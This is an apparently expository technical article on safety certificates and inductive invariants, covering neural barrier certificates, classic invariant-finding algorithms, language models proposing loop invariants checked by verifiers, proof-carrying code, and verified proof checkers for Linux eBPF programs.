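| System | Numbers in the state | Training | Checking | Boxes visited in checking |
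|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a strong motor | 2 | 1.7 minutes | 1.8 seconds | 12 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 48.7 minutes | 2.7 seconds | 17,940 |
| Drone that knows its full state | 6 | 1.5 hours | 49 seconds | 154 million |
| Drone that has only lidar readings | 8 | 2.0 hours | 0.8 hours | 2.7 billion |

The last drone moves in a vertical plane. Its state has four numbers that describe its motion and four that give the errors in its estimates of them. An earlier method, which trained on individual counterexamples, took 7.5 minutes to train for this drone but 8.9 hours to check. Training on single points can remove every violation it finds and still leave a function whose computed bounds are too loose. Shi and colleagues trained on the bounds, splitting difficult boxes during training, and then gave the resulting boxes to the checker. When the checker started from one large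 box instead, it had not finished after 12 hours.

The drone's certificate also covers a much smaller share of the states considered. The controller provably returns the pendulum to rest from about 88% of the box of states studied, but it does so for the eight-dimensional drone from only about 0.1% of its box. Part of this drop is due to geometry, because even the largest ball inside an eight-dimensional cube fills only 1.6% of it.

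The difficulty of finding a certificate depends on more than the system's dimension. Kranzlmüller and colleagues built the barrier conditions into the training loss, computed over whole sets of states, so that a loss of zero is itself a proof. They tested 13 systems with two to nine dimensions, ten times each from random starting networks, and obtained a certificate every time. A nine-dimensional system took 1.1 seconds on average, while a two-dimensional one with exponential terms took 19 seconds. On the latter, the simplest type of network never produced a certificate within 10,000 rounds of training. FOSSIL, an established tool, succeeded in only 70% of attempts on a six-dimensional linear system and 80% on an eight-dimensional one, although it took just 1.6 seconds on the nine-dimensional system.

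FOSSIL did much worse on a model of interacting populations in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026). With three populations, it had not finished after 12 hours. The paper's own method certified a 13,659-dimensional network of oscillators in 787 seconds, using only 13,666 simulator queries.

The method achieves this by assuming that the system is monotone, meaning that raising any number in the state now never lowers any number later. It also assumes that raising a number never makes an unsafe state safe. Traffic is an example if "unsafe" means that some stretch of road is too crowded. The certificate B can then be monotone as well, so the checker can do the step check for an entire box using only two corners. If any state in the box has a value of B within the limit, the lowest corner does too. No state in the box leads to a higher value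 of B than the top corner does. The checker therefore only has to confirm that, if the lowest corner is within the limit, the state after the top corner is too.

Even so, one-step certificates could take a lot of computation. The method needed 103,000 boxes for a traffic model with just two dimensions. For the 1,000-dimensional model, Alavi and colleagues instead used a condition that covers 50,000 steps at a time, which means much of that proof comes from simulation. They point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but all their test systems were already monotone.

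*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) improves the counterexamples used in training by returning whole regions of failing states, which produced certificates for tasks where single points had failed. One certificate kept a real vehicle clear of obstacles, but high-dimensional systems remain future work. For random systems, *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) checks the supermartingale condition on a grid and uses a limit on how fast the function can change to cover the points in between. Halving the grid's spacing doubles the number of points along each dimension, so an eight-dimensional grid needs 256 times as many points.

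All these proofs rely on the checking software. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which Shi and colleagues used, had one such failure and settled 3,164 cases correctly.

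### Value functions and process reward models

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, often produces a similar function as a by-product. This value function gives the expected total reward from each state, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose a system receives a reward of 1 at every step it spends at its goal, where it stays forever, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The value at the goal is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The values one, two and three steps away are 9, 8.1 and 7.29. Subtracting all four values from 10 gives 0, 1, 1.9 and 2.71, a measure that falls with every step towards the goal.

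Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that this works much more generally, including for systems that act by chance. With suitable rewards, the value function yields a valid certificate if the system's way of choosing actions meets the requirement with probability 1 and the expected waiting times share an upper limit. The theorem assumes that the system meets the requirement, so someone still has to check a trained system's value function. In experiments on a small grid world, they solved for the values directly and then checked the certificate's conditions; learned values would only be approximate.

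A process reward model is trained to score each step of a language model's written reasoning, so it also puts a number on partial progress. According to *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), labelling individual steps is expensive, so developers often have the language model finish the solution several times from a given step and use the share of correct answers as that step's label. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025) describes this as estimating a value function, where the state is the reasoning so far and the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer. The exact value of a state would be the probability of reaching a correct answer from it, just as x/10 is the probability that the random walk reaches 10. This value would also satisfy the step condition, because the current probability is the average of the probabilities after the next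 step.

Training gives only an estimate of that probability. If the true probability is 0.9 and the label comes from eight attempts, all eight succeed 43% of the time, which makes the label 1. Developers measure how well the scores work on average. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), for example, tests how well models find the first wrong step in solutions that people have already marked. General reasoning models used as judges sometimes solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, or got stuck repeating themselves.

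A function can be accurate on average and still fail to give a valid bound. Suppose a learned function for the random walk is correct at ten of the 11 states but gives 0.05 instead of 0.2 at state 2. Its bound for a walk starting at 2 is then four times too low. The step check catches this error because the expected value after a step from 2 is 0.2, which is more than 0.05.

Process reward models can still be useful without passing such a check. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a common practice that beats majority voting: generate several solutions, score each by its worst step, and keep the highest-scoring one. This requires only that better solutions usually score higher. Even an exact value would measure the chance of a correct final answer, not whether the step is valid. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which the final answer is right but the steps are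 completely flawed.

To turn such scores into a guarantee, we would need to assign each partial solution a number that is never negative, is at least 1 at every wrong final answer, and never rises on average under the language model's own probabilities. We would have to prove that these conditions hold for every partial solution the model could write. A vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10^50 texts of only ten pieces, and no method in these studies gives bounds that hold for large groups of texts at once, as boxes do for the drone.

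## How are inductive invariants found, and how well do language models find them?

Given a candidate invariant, a solver (a program that looks for values that make a formula true) can usually do the start, step and goal checks. For the step check, it looks for a counterexample to induction, and the main methods for finding invariants differ in what they do with that counterexample.

### Houdini

Houdini, which Cormac Flanagan and Rustan Leino published in 2001, starts with a long list of candidate conditions and deletes those that are false in some starting state. Then it assumes all the remaining candidates, checks which of them can fail after one step, and deletes those. Because the deleted candidates were among the assumptions, it repeats the check until a round deletes nothing.

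For the ledger with a budget of 100, the list might be spent = 0, pending ≤ 50, spent ≤ 50, pending ≥ 0 and spent + pending ≤ 100. All five are true at the start.

| Round | Deleted | Step that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pending ≤ 50 | Order 10 from (0, 50) |
| 1 | spent = 0 | Settle 50 from (0, 50) |
| 2 | spent ≤ 50 | Settle 50 from (50, 50) |
| 3 | nothing | |

The condition spent ≤ 50 passes the first round only because spent = 0 and pending ≤ 50 are still among the assumptions. The two conditions left at the end are the ledger's invariant from the first section.

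If some of the candidates together form an inductive invariant, Houdini keeps all of them. Until one is deleted, every check assumes them all, so each still holds after the step, and none can be the first deleted. The result is therefore the strongest inductive invariant that can be built from candidates on the list. With m candidates, Houdini takes at most m + 1 rounds.

Houdini can only find invariants built from conditions on its list. If the list lacked spent + pending ≤ 100, only pending ≥ 0 would survive, and that does not imply the property. For a system with 100 yes-or-no variables, a list of every condition of the form "this or that" with at most two variables, each possibly negated, has 20,000 candidates. Allowing three variables raises the total to about 1.3 million, and allowing any number raises it to about 5 × 10^47. Feldman, Immerman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Complexity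 and Information in Invariant Inference* that Houdini stays efficient as long as the number of variables per condition has a fixed limit, but that some systems then have no invariant on the list.

### k-induction

k-induction avoids the search for extra conditions by keeping the original property and assuming it for k consecutive states. It checks that the first k states of every run satisfy the property, and that whenever k consecutive states satisfy it, the next state does too. With k = 1, this is ordinary induction.

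Suppose a system starts at 0 and alternates between 0 and 1. It also has steps from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4, which no run takes. The property to prove is that the state is never 4. Ordinary induction fails because 3 satisfies the property but leads to 4. Induction with k = 2 fails because 2 and 3 both satisfy the property, and the sequence 2, 3 leads to 4. Induction with k = 3 works because no step leads to 2, so three good states in a row can never come just before 4.

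k-induction fails on the ledger for every k. The rules allow settling 0, which changes nothing, so a run can stay at the unreachable state (90, 50) for k states and then break the limit by settling 50.

A common refinement requires the k states to be different. This rules out waiting at (90, 50), but the ledger can also start from the unreachable state (−1000, 1140) and settle 1 at a time. It then passes through 1,101 different states before spent exceeds 100, and a lower starting point gives a longer sequence. If we add the condition spent ≥ 0 and allow only whole amounts, the refined method succeeds, but only when k is at least 102. With the condition spent + pending ≤ 100 instead, k = 1 is enough.

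### IC3

IC3, which Aaron Bradley published in 2011, builds new conditions out of counterexamples to induction. It was designed for circuits, where a state is a list of yes-or-no values. To run it on the ledger, we can give it three yes-or-no facts: whether spent ≥ 90, whether pending ≥ 50, and whether spent + pending > 100.

The first counterexample to spent ≤ 100 might again be (90, 50), where all three facts are true. IC3 checks whether the ledger can reach a state with these three facts within one step of the start. It cannot, because one step leads at most to (0, 100). If IC3 excluded only this combination of facts, it might go on excluding small groups of states forever. So it generalises by dropping facts one at a time, as long as no state within one step of the start satisfies all the remaining ones.

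The result depends on the order in which IC3 drops facts. If it drops the facts about spent and pending, spent + pending > 100 remains, and the new condition is spent + pending ≤ 100. If it drops the fact about the sum and then the one about pending, the new condition is spent < 90. This condition does not hold in every state the ledger can reach, because ordering 90 and settling it leads to (90, 0) in two steps.

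IC3 can recover from this mistake because it keeps a series of conditions called frames. Frame F0 describes the starting states, and frame Fj holds in every state that a run can reach within j steps. The condition spent < 90 belongs in F1, where it is correct, but not in F2.

The state (90, 50) therefore appears again in F2. To exclude it there, IC3 must first exclude from F1 the states that lead to it, such as (80, 60). In that state, spent ≥ 90 is false and the other two facts are true. This time IC3 cannot drop the fact about the sum, because the remaining description, spent < 90 and pending ≥ 50, also fits (0, 50), which the system can reach after a single order. It can drop the other two facts, so it arrives at spent + pending ≤ 100 whichever fact it tries to drop first.

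Every step preserves this condition, so IC3 can carry it forward to F2 and F3. Both frames then consist of spent ≤ 100 and spent + pending ≤ 100. When two neighbouring frames are equal, the frame is an inductive invariant, because every step from a state in the first ends in the second. If the backward search had reached a starting state, the chain of states would have been a real run that violates the property.

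Someone still had to think of the sum spent + pending. Versions of IC3 for programs with numbers need their own way to generate such expressions.

Houdini only checks whether steps from states that satisfy a set of conditions end in states that satisfy the same set, while IC3 can also check whether steps from states that satisfy one condition end in states that satisfy another. Feldman and colleagues prove that this can make an exponential difference. In their example, an n-bit number starts at 0 and grows by an even amount at each step, and the property is that its bits are never all 1. A setting fixed at the start determines which bit is the lowest. The invariant is that the lowest bit is 0, which takes n short conditions to state, one for each setting.

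Excluding the odd numbers one at a time would take exponentially many solver calls, but a simplified IC3 takes about n². Every method that tests only whole candidates takes exponentially many calls in the worst case on the class of systems that includes this example. Houdini could still solve this example because each condition in the example's invariant involves only two variables, but other invariants in the class have much longer conditions.

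### Why no method always works

Feldman and colleagues also prove a limit on methods, including IC3, whose only information about a system's steps comes from answers to questions of the form "does every step from a state satisfying α end in a state satisfying β?". These methods are given the starting states and the bad states but not the program. The task is to decide whether a system of yes-or-no variables has an invariant whose length is at most some fixed polynomial in the number of variables. In the worst case this takes exponentially many questions, even with unlimited computing power between questions.

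The proof uses a table with 2^n rows and 2^n columns and a yes or a no in each cell. The system goes through the table cell by cell, and each step depends on at most one cell. It ends in a bad state unless some row contains only yeses. If such a row exists, the system also has a short invariant.

An opponent could leave the table blank at first and answer "no" to a question whenever the earlier answers allow it. Each "no" fixes at most one cell, because one bad step is enough to justify it. A "yes" fixes no further cells, because the opponent gives it only when the earlier answers already force it. After fewer than 2^n questions, at least one row has no fixed cells, so it could still be all yeses, which would make the system safe. But every row also has at least one unfixed cell, so every row could still contain a no, which would make the system unsafe. The method has received the same answers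 in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

The system has 2n + 3 variables, so a system with 103 variables can require 2^50 questions, about 10^15. The theorem does not imply that ordinary circuits are this hard, and it does not apply to methods that analyse the program's text.

For systems with unlimited memory, the problem can be undecidable, meaning that no program gives the right answer in every case. In *Decidability of Inferring Inductive Invariants*, Padon, Immerman and colleagues (2016) ask whether a system has an invariant in a given language, which even a safe system may lack, as in the abacus arithmetic example. They found a language for programs with linked lists in which a solver can always check a given invariant, but no program can always decide whether one exists.

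Their proof starts from a machine with two counters, since no general method can decide whether such machines halt. It builds a system that runs the machine and, at each step, raises or lowers a third counter by 2. The third counter starts at 0, so it is never 1, and this is the property to prove. If the machine halts, the system has only finitely many reachable states, and an invariant can list them. If it runs forever, the invariant has to express that the third counter is even. The counters are lengths of linked lists, and the language cannot express that a list has even length. An invariant therefore exists exactly when the machine halts, so a program that could decide whether one exists would also decide whether the machine halts.

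The undecidability result depends on the language in which invariants are written. The proof uses a language that allows statements about all elements of a list and statements that some element exists, but neither kind nested inside the other. If only statements about all elements are allowed, the problem becomes decidable for singly linked lists, although the running time can be astronomical. Adding a single unrestricted relation between elements makes it undecidable again. Padon and colleagues also found a narrower decidable language for a distributed protocol in which network switches learn routes from the packets that pass through them. That language can express an invariant proving that packets never travel in circles.

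Similar results hold for arithmetic. *Undecidability of Inferring Linear Integer Invariants* (Shoham, 2018) describes a program that takes a positive whole number x. One loop runs x times and adds x to y₁ each time. A second loop runs 2x times and adds x to y₂ each time. At the end, y₂ = 2y₁. No linear invariant proves this property, even though the property and every line of the program are linear, meaning that they never multiply two variables.

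Between the loops, y₁ = x². A linear formula describes a finite number of regions with flat sides, and each region contains all the points between any two of its points. Since x can take infinitely many even values, some region contains the states for two of them. If these are x = 2 with y₁ = 4 and x = 4 with y₁ = 16, the region also contains the midpoint, x = 3 with y₁ = 10. From there the second loop ends with y₂ = 18, but 2y₁ = 20. Any other pair leads to the same kind of failure. By running a counter machine alongside this program, Shoham proves that no program can always decide whether a linear invariant exists.

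Monniaux (2026), in *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems*, extends this to invariants made up of one set of linear inequalities for each place in the program. The problem is undecidable with six or more numerical variables, decidable with one, and open for two to five.

A program can still try all such invariants one after another. It will eventually find one if one exists, but otherwise it never stops. The problem is decidable for linear programs if the inequalities have a fixed shape, such as a ≤ x ≤ b, and only the constants are unknown. Practical tools use rules of thumb, which can be fragile. Monniaux mentions an analysis that can fail after someone adds a calculation that doesn't affect the rest of the program.

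### Letting a language model guess

The undecidability results concern methods that must always give an answer, but a language model can guess an invariant and leave the checking to a solver. In an early study from 2023, Kexin Pei and colleagues compared models' guesses with conditions that another tool had inferred from test runs. Those conditions can be wrong. Newer studies check the guesses with a verifier. The newest model in the studies below, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came out in February 2026, so their scores do not show what the models of late 2026 can do.

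Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, give a model a C program and ask for one condition that holds at one of its loops. UAutomizer, a verifier that works without language models, then gets two tasks in parallel:

1. Prove that the condition always holds at that loop.
2. Prove the desired property, assuming the condition.

The property counts as proved only if both tasks succeed, so a wrong guess cannot make a false property pass. If the property is false, some run violates it. If the guessed condition holds throughout that run, the second task fails because the run satisfies the assumption but violates the property. If the condition fails somewhere in that run, the first task fails.

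For example, a model might suggest "spent + pending ≤ 50 and pending ≥ 0" to prove that the ledger never spends more than 50. The suggestion implies the claim, so the second task succeeds, but the first fails because the ledger accepts an order of 60. The attempt wastes some computing time and proves nothing. The argument depends on the verifier being correct.

A correct guess can be useless too. Knowing that x > 0 doesn't help much to prove that x is never 700, but knowing that x always leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 does help, because 700 leaves no remainder.

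The researchers tested nine models on 866 problems from a software verification competition. The table gives results for four of the models. Extra problems are those UAutomizer could not solve alone within the same time limit. The times include the time the model took.

| Model | Guesses that UAutomizer proved correct | Extra problems solved within 60 seconds | Extra problems solved within 500 seconds |
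|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 710 | 21 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 689 | 17 | 1 |
| o3 | 550 | 17 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 342 | 5 | 0 |

With the longer limit, the models solved almost nothing that UAutomizer could not solve alone. Using the best of eight guesses from GPT-5.2 raised its numbers only to 25 and 3. On another set of problems, none of which UAutomizer had solved in ten minutes, GPT-5.2's guesses led to 24 solutions. How much a model adds therefore depends heavily on the choice of problems.

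Wei and colleagues also examined 50 guesses from the three best models for which the verifier had run out of time. Only seven were wrong. Nineteen just repeated the property they were supposed to help prove, and four more nearly did. Nine were trivial, such as simple bounds on a variable. Five were strong but did not help the verifier finish in time, and in the remaining six cases the property itself was false.

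### Correct guesses and faster proofs

Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, used an earlier set of these problems and focused on 123 hard ones, which take UAutomizer more than 15 seconds. They ran UAutomizer with and without the model's guess and counted whichever run finished first, so a useless guess adds no time in their results, although it uses extra computing power.

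GPT-5.2's guesses were correct in 72% of cases but sped up the proof in only 37%. Where they helped, the proof was almost 11 times faster on average. Over all 123 problems, the average time fell from 193 seconds to 163, including the time the model took to answer. One reason for the modest gain is that UAutomizer ran out of time on 20 problems, and GPT-5.2's guesses helped it finish only two or three of them in each run.

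The paper's main result is about training small models. UAutomizer's proofs are an obvious source of training examples because they contain invariants, but these can be very long. In one program, x starts at 0 and y at 100, and a loop adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y until y ≤ 0. The property to prove is that x > y when the loop ends. UAutomizer's invariant lists 21 cases. A language model rewrote it as 5x + 3y = 300. Each pass preserves this equation because it adds 15 to 5x and subtracts 15 from 3y. When the loop ends, y ≤ 0, so 5x ≥ 300 and x ≥ 60 > y. The shorter invariant also made verification twice as fast.

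The researchers had a language model rewrite long invariants in this way and kept only the rewrites that passed UAutomizer's checks. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, gave correct invariants for 23% of the hard problems before training, 29% after training on the raw invariants and 44% after training on the rewritten ones. Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family, was correct in only 43% of cases after the same training. GPT-5.2 was correct far more often, but both averaged 163 seconds, so the share of correct guesses is a poor measure of how much a model helps.

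### Telling the model where its reasoning failed

If the verifier rejects a guess, the model can try again, and feedback on what went wrong may help. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) present LORIS, a tool that looks for the mistake in the model's reasoning.

In one of their examples, a counter j goes from 1 to m, and each pass of the loop raises or lowers a by 1. The property is that a ends up between −m and m. The model correctly suggested that a always lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, but it left out the condition j ≤ m + 1. LORIS then did the following:

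1. It asked the model to prove, step by step and in ordinary language, the check that had failed.
2. A second session of the same model translated each step into a formula of the form "if this, then that".
3. A solver tested each formula. It rejected "if j > m, then j = m + 1", because j could also be m + 2.
4. LORIS told the model which step was wrong and why, and the model added j ≤ m + 1.

The tests covered 460 C programs with one loop each, and the researchers ran each tool five times on every program. They compared LORIS with two earlier tools, LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv, which give the model concrete counterexamples and assemble invariants from pieces of its answers. With GPT-4.1, the results were:

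| Tool | Programs solved at least once | Share of runs that succeeded | Average time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LORIS | 445 | 93.1% | 56 seconds |
| LaM4Inv | 414 | 84.6% | 41 seconds |
| Clause2Inv | 409 | 84.9% | 12 seconds |

LORIS also solved the most programs with each of the four other models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although a slightly larger share of Clause2Inv's runs succeeded with GPT-4o-mini. Of 50 further programs that involve non-linear properties, LORIS solved 47 with o4-mini, compared with 46 for Clause2Inv and 30 for LaM4Inv.

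GPT-4.1 solved 140 of the 460 programs only after feedback, and never on its first try in any of the five runs. That count does not separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of having another try.

The translation into formulas was unreliable. Li and colleagues checked 108 translated steps by hand and found 90 correct. A bad translation can mislead the model, but it can't make a wrong invariant pass, because a separate verifier, Frama-C, checks the invariant itself.

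In some failures, the model misunderstood the program as a whole. One program's loop has a branch that changes y to −y but can never run. It requires y > 10w and z ≥ 100x, but z always equals 10w and y is never more than 100x. The model assumed that y could become negative, and after feedback it repaired only the details of that assumption. In other cases the model responded to a failed step check by weakening or deleting the invariant, when it needed to add a condition.

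### Filling gaps in longer proofs

Proofs about larger programs need more than loop invariants. In Verus, a verifier for the Rust programming language, programmers also write lemmas, which are small auxiliary theorems, and assertions between lines of code. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (Xie and Wang, 2026) tests whether models can fill gaps in such proofs.

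VCoT-Bench is a test of 1,988 tasks built from 150 verified programs. The solver's proofs are too detailed to read (for one short program, the proof runs to 10,003 lines), so language models turned them into readable steps, and Verus checked the results. On average, the new proofs had 6.5 times as many lines as the programmers' originals. Removing parts of the new proofs produced the tasks.

Ten models attempted the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 72% when a tenth of the proof's blocks were missing, but only 17% when it had to write the whole proof. When only one kind of step was missing, it scored 69% on loop invariants, 52% on lemmas and 40% on assertions. It scored 46% on gaps in the middle of a proof, compared with 69% at the beginning and 66% at the end. Extended reasoning did not always help. On loop invariants, the small open model Qwen 3 scored 27% without it and 10% with it.

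Another language model, GPT-5 mini, judged whether the meaning of each answer was right by comparing it with the reference proof, so these scores don't measure the share of programs that the models verified. GPT-5 mini's verdicts matched the researchers' own in 93% of cases, but a valid proof that differs from the reference might lose points. An answer with correct syntax but the wrong meaning still earns a quarter of a point, so a model could score 17% without a single correct proof. The models also had only one attempt and no feedback from the verifier, whereas in Li and colleagues' tests 41% of GPT-4.1's successful runs needed at least one round of feedback.

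## How can a certificate from an untrusted source be checked safely?

A language model's wrong guess about an invariant does no harm if a verifier tests the guess. Other untrusted sources can likewise do the hard work of producing a certificate, which the recipient then checks with a much simpler program.

### Certifying algorithms

A certifying algorithm outputs a witness with each answer, which makes the answer easy to check. Suppose a program has to decide whether a graph (a set of points with lines between some of them) is two-colourable. A graph is two-colourable if we can colour every point red or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, so checking its answer means solving the problem again.

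Suppose a certifying program tests whether the points of a graph can be coloured red or blue so that the two ends of each line have different colours. If the answer is yes, the program outputs such a colouring, and the checker confirms that the ends of each line differ. If the answer is no, the witness is a cycle with an odd number of lines, such as A–B–C–D–E–A. If A is red, then B must be blue, C red, D blue and E red, but a line joins E to A, and both are red. Starting with blue fails in the same way. The checker only has to confirm that the graph contains these five lines.

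Every graph that is not two-colourable contains an odd cycle, so a correct program can always supply a witness. The user doesn't need to know this theorem. If it were false, the program would sometimes have no witness, but the checker would still reject any wrong answer.

Such a witness covers one answer for one input, so a program that will run on many inputs needs a certificate that covers all its runs.

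### Proof-carrying code

An operating system's kernel is the part with full control of the machine. Users sometimes want to run their own small programs inside it for speed, but a faulty one could corrupt the whole system. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that such programs carry a proof of their own safety. Their method, proof-carrying code, has four steps:

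1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. It consists of rules for deriving proof obligations from a program, the rules of logic that a proof may use, and a precondition that the recipient guarantees when it starts the program.
2. The producer sends machine code with an invariant for each loop and a proof that the code obeys the policy.
3. The recipient derives the proof obligations from the code it has received.
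4. A small checker tests whether the proof establishes exactly those obligations. If it does, the program can run without further safety checks.

In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table entry made up of two words, a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both, but may write to the data word only if the tag is not 0. The kernel starts the program with the tag's address in register r0, and the data word is 8 bytes further on. This program adds 1 to the data word if the tag allows it:

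```
1   r1 := r0 + 8
2   r0 := memory[r0 + 8]
3   r2 := memory[r1 - 8]
4   r0 := r0 + 1
5   if r2 = 0, go to 7
6   memory[r1] := r0
7   return
```

The recipient works backwards from the end, as in Hoare's rule for assignment. Line 6 is safe if the program may write to address r1. Because of the test in line 5, this has to be true only if r2 is not 0. Line 4 changes r0, which the condition doesn't mention, so the condition stays the same. Lines 3 and 2 each add the requirement that the program may read the address in that line. Line 1 replaces r1 with r0 + 8. The resulting obligations are:

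- The program may read address r0 + 8.
- The program may read address r0 + 8 − 8.
- If the word at r0 + 8 − 8 is not 0, the program may write to r0 + 8.

The precondition grants all these permissions, provided that r0 + 8 − 8 = r0. This equation needs a proof because registers hold 64 bits and sums wrap around at 2^64. The policy's rule for the equation requires r0 to be a valid register value, so the precondition also includes that requirement. Checking the whole proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

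Working backwards through a loop would never end, so the recipient stops at the loop's invariant. The example program in *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) adds up the integers in a list, and its loop invariant is that one register holds a list of the right type and another holds an integer. The proof must meet the usual three obligations for a loop, and a wrong invariant makes at least one of them impossible to prove.

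### Why tampering doesn't help

Suppose an attacker changes line 6 so that it writes to r1 − 8, which is the tag's address. The recipient's obligations now include permission to write to the tag. The precondition does not grant that permission, so the old proof no longer proves the obligations and the attacker cannot make a valid new one. If the attacker changes the proof instead, it will usually break a rule or prove the wrong formula, and the checker will reject it. If the changed proof still proves the obligations, the change is harmless.

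If the attacker changes line 4 to add 2 instead of 1, the obligations stay the same, so the recipient accepts the program with its original proof. The program is still safe because it reads and writes only where the policy allows. It no longer does what its author intended, but the policy doesn't cover that.

This protection works only if the recipient derives the obligations itself. If it accepted the producer's list, an attacker could attach a valid proof about a harmless program to a harmful one. A digital signature would reveal the change to line 4, but it shows only where a program came from, and someone can sign an unsafe program.

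### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that examine each incoming network packet and decide whether to pass it to an application. Their policy let a filter read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It also allowed only forward jumps, which guaranteed that every filter would finish. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language and ran them on a 175-megahertz computer.

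| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Total size with proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. The usual alternative, the Berkeley Packet Filter, interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran, which made it about ten times slower. For the TCP filter, the time saved over the Berkeley Packet Filter exceeded the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets, or just over a second of traffic on the researchers' network. When the alternative was machine code with added run-time checks, it took 28,000 packets to make up the checking time.

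None of these filters had a loop, but Necula and Lee also certified a 39-instruction checksum routine that did. Its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. They had to write the loop invariant by hand, and they considered finding such invariants the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically.

### Certificates in today's Linux kernel

Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel through eBPF, the extended Berkeley Packet Filter. A verifier analyses each program first, but it can reject safe programs because it doesn't track how values in different registers are related.

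*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte u and takes up at most 800 − u bytes, so it always fits. The verifier tracks only the separate ranges of the start and the length, each 0 to 800, so it calculates that the second record could end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

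Sun (2025), in the patch series *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, proposed a remedy called BCF. When the verifier cannot show that a program is safe at some point, the kernel writes a formula stating that the program reaches that point and fails the safety check there. If no values make the formula true, the program is safe at that point. A solver outside the kernel looks for a proof that no such values exist, and the kernel checks the proof. The solver has more than 500,000 lines of code, while BCF's checker has about 5,000.

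With BCF, the verifier could accept 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. In Sun's tests, proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took up to about three seconds to check.

At present, the verifier computes which states can occur at each loop. Sun also suggests that in future a program outside the kernel could instead supply a set of states for each block of code, and the kernel would check that every step from a state in one block's set leads to a state in the next block's set. Those sets would be an inductive invariant with one assertion per place in the code, as in Floyd's flowcharts. VEP, a tool by Wu, Feng and colleagues, already verifies annotated eBPF programs outside the kernel and has a small checker for the resulting bytecode.

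### Keel's certificates and its checker

Keel is a replacement for BCF's checker and comes with a proof of its own correctness. It accepts the same certificates. Each certificate is a list of 32-bit numbers in two parts. The first part is a pool of terms, such as u and 800 − u, which the rest of the certificate refers to by position. The second part lists the proof's steps. Each step names one of 50 rules, the earlier steps it relies on, and any terms the rule needs.

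Exactly one step assumes the formula, and the checker confirms that this is the same formula the kernel wrote. The last step must conclude "false". For the two records, the certificate is 33 steps and 852 bytes long. Twenty steps only handle conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The rest show that the second record ends at u + (800 − u) = 800, which contradicts the assumption that it ends after byte 800.

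As it works through the steps, the checker keeps the pool of terms and the conclusion of each completed step. Cai and colleagues prove it sound with an inductive invariant: every conclusion so far follows from the formula. The three checks are:

- **Start:** There are no conclusions yet, so the invariant is true.
- **Step:** For each of the 50 rules, if the earlier conclusions follow from the formula, so does the new one.
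- **Goal:** If "false" follows from the formula, no values can make the formula true.

The step check failed for one of BCF's rules about signed numbers. The rule replaces the comparison y · a < x · a with three conditions: y and x differ, a is not 0, and y < x is true exactly when a > 0 is. This is correct for ordinary whole numbers, but in 8-bit arithmetic 64 · 2 wraps around to −128. With y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, the comparison becomes −128 < 0, which is true. The replacement is false, because 2 > 0 is true but 64 < 0 is not.

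A rule that equates true with false can prove anything. Cai and colleagues used such a rule to build a 13-step certificate that BCF's checker accepts for every formula, so an attacker could use the certificate to get an unsafe program past a safety check. Keel's version of the rule requires enough bits to hold the product.

This was one of 13 bugs they found in BCF's checker. Another made the checker accept certain steps without checking them, whatever equation the sender had written. Such steps made up 7.2% of the proof steps for 361 program files from BCF's evaluation. Sun's tests with software that looks for memory errors had found none, but one of the 13 bugs makes the checker write outside an array.

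Cai and colleagues wrote the checker twice: once as a mathematical specification in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and once as about 6,600 lines of C for the kernel. They proved the following:

- If the specification accepts a certificate, no values make the formula true.
- If the C program accepts a certificate, so does the specification. The C program also never performs an operation that the C language leaves undefined, and it frees all the memory it allocates.
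- The C program's running time and memory use are at most proportional to the size of its input.

The last result is a way to protect the kernel from certificates designed to keep it busy. The kernel starts with one budget for time and another for memory, both based on the size of the input. It deducts from them before doing any work whose time or memory use depends on the input, and rejects the certificate if either budget runs out. The time budget works like a ranking function. Running out could make the kernel reject a safe program but never accept an unsafe one. No certificate in the tests exhausted either budget.

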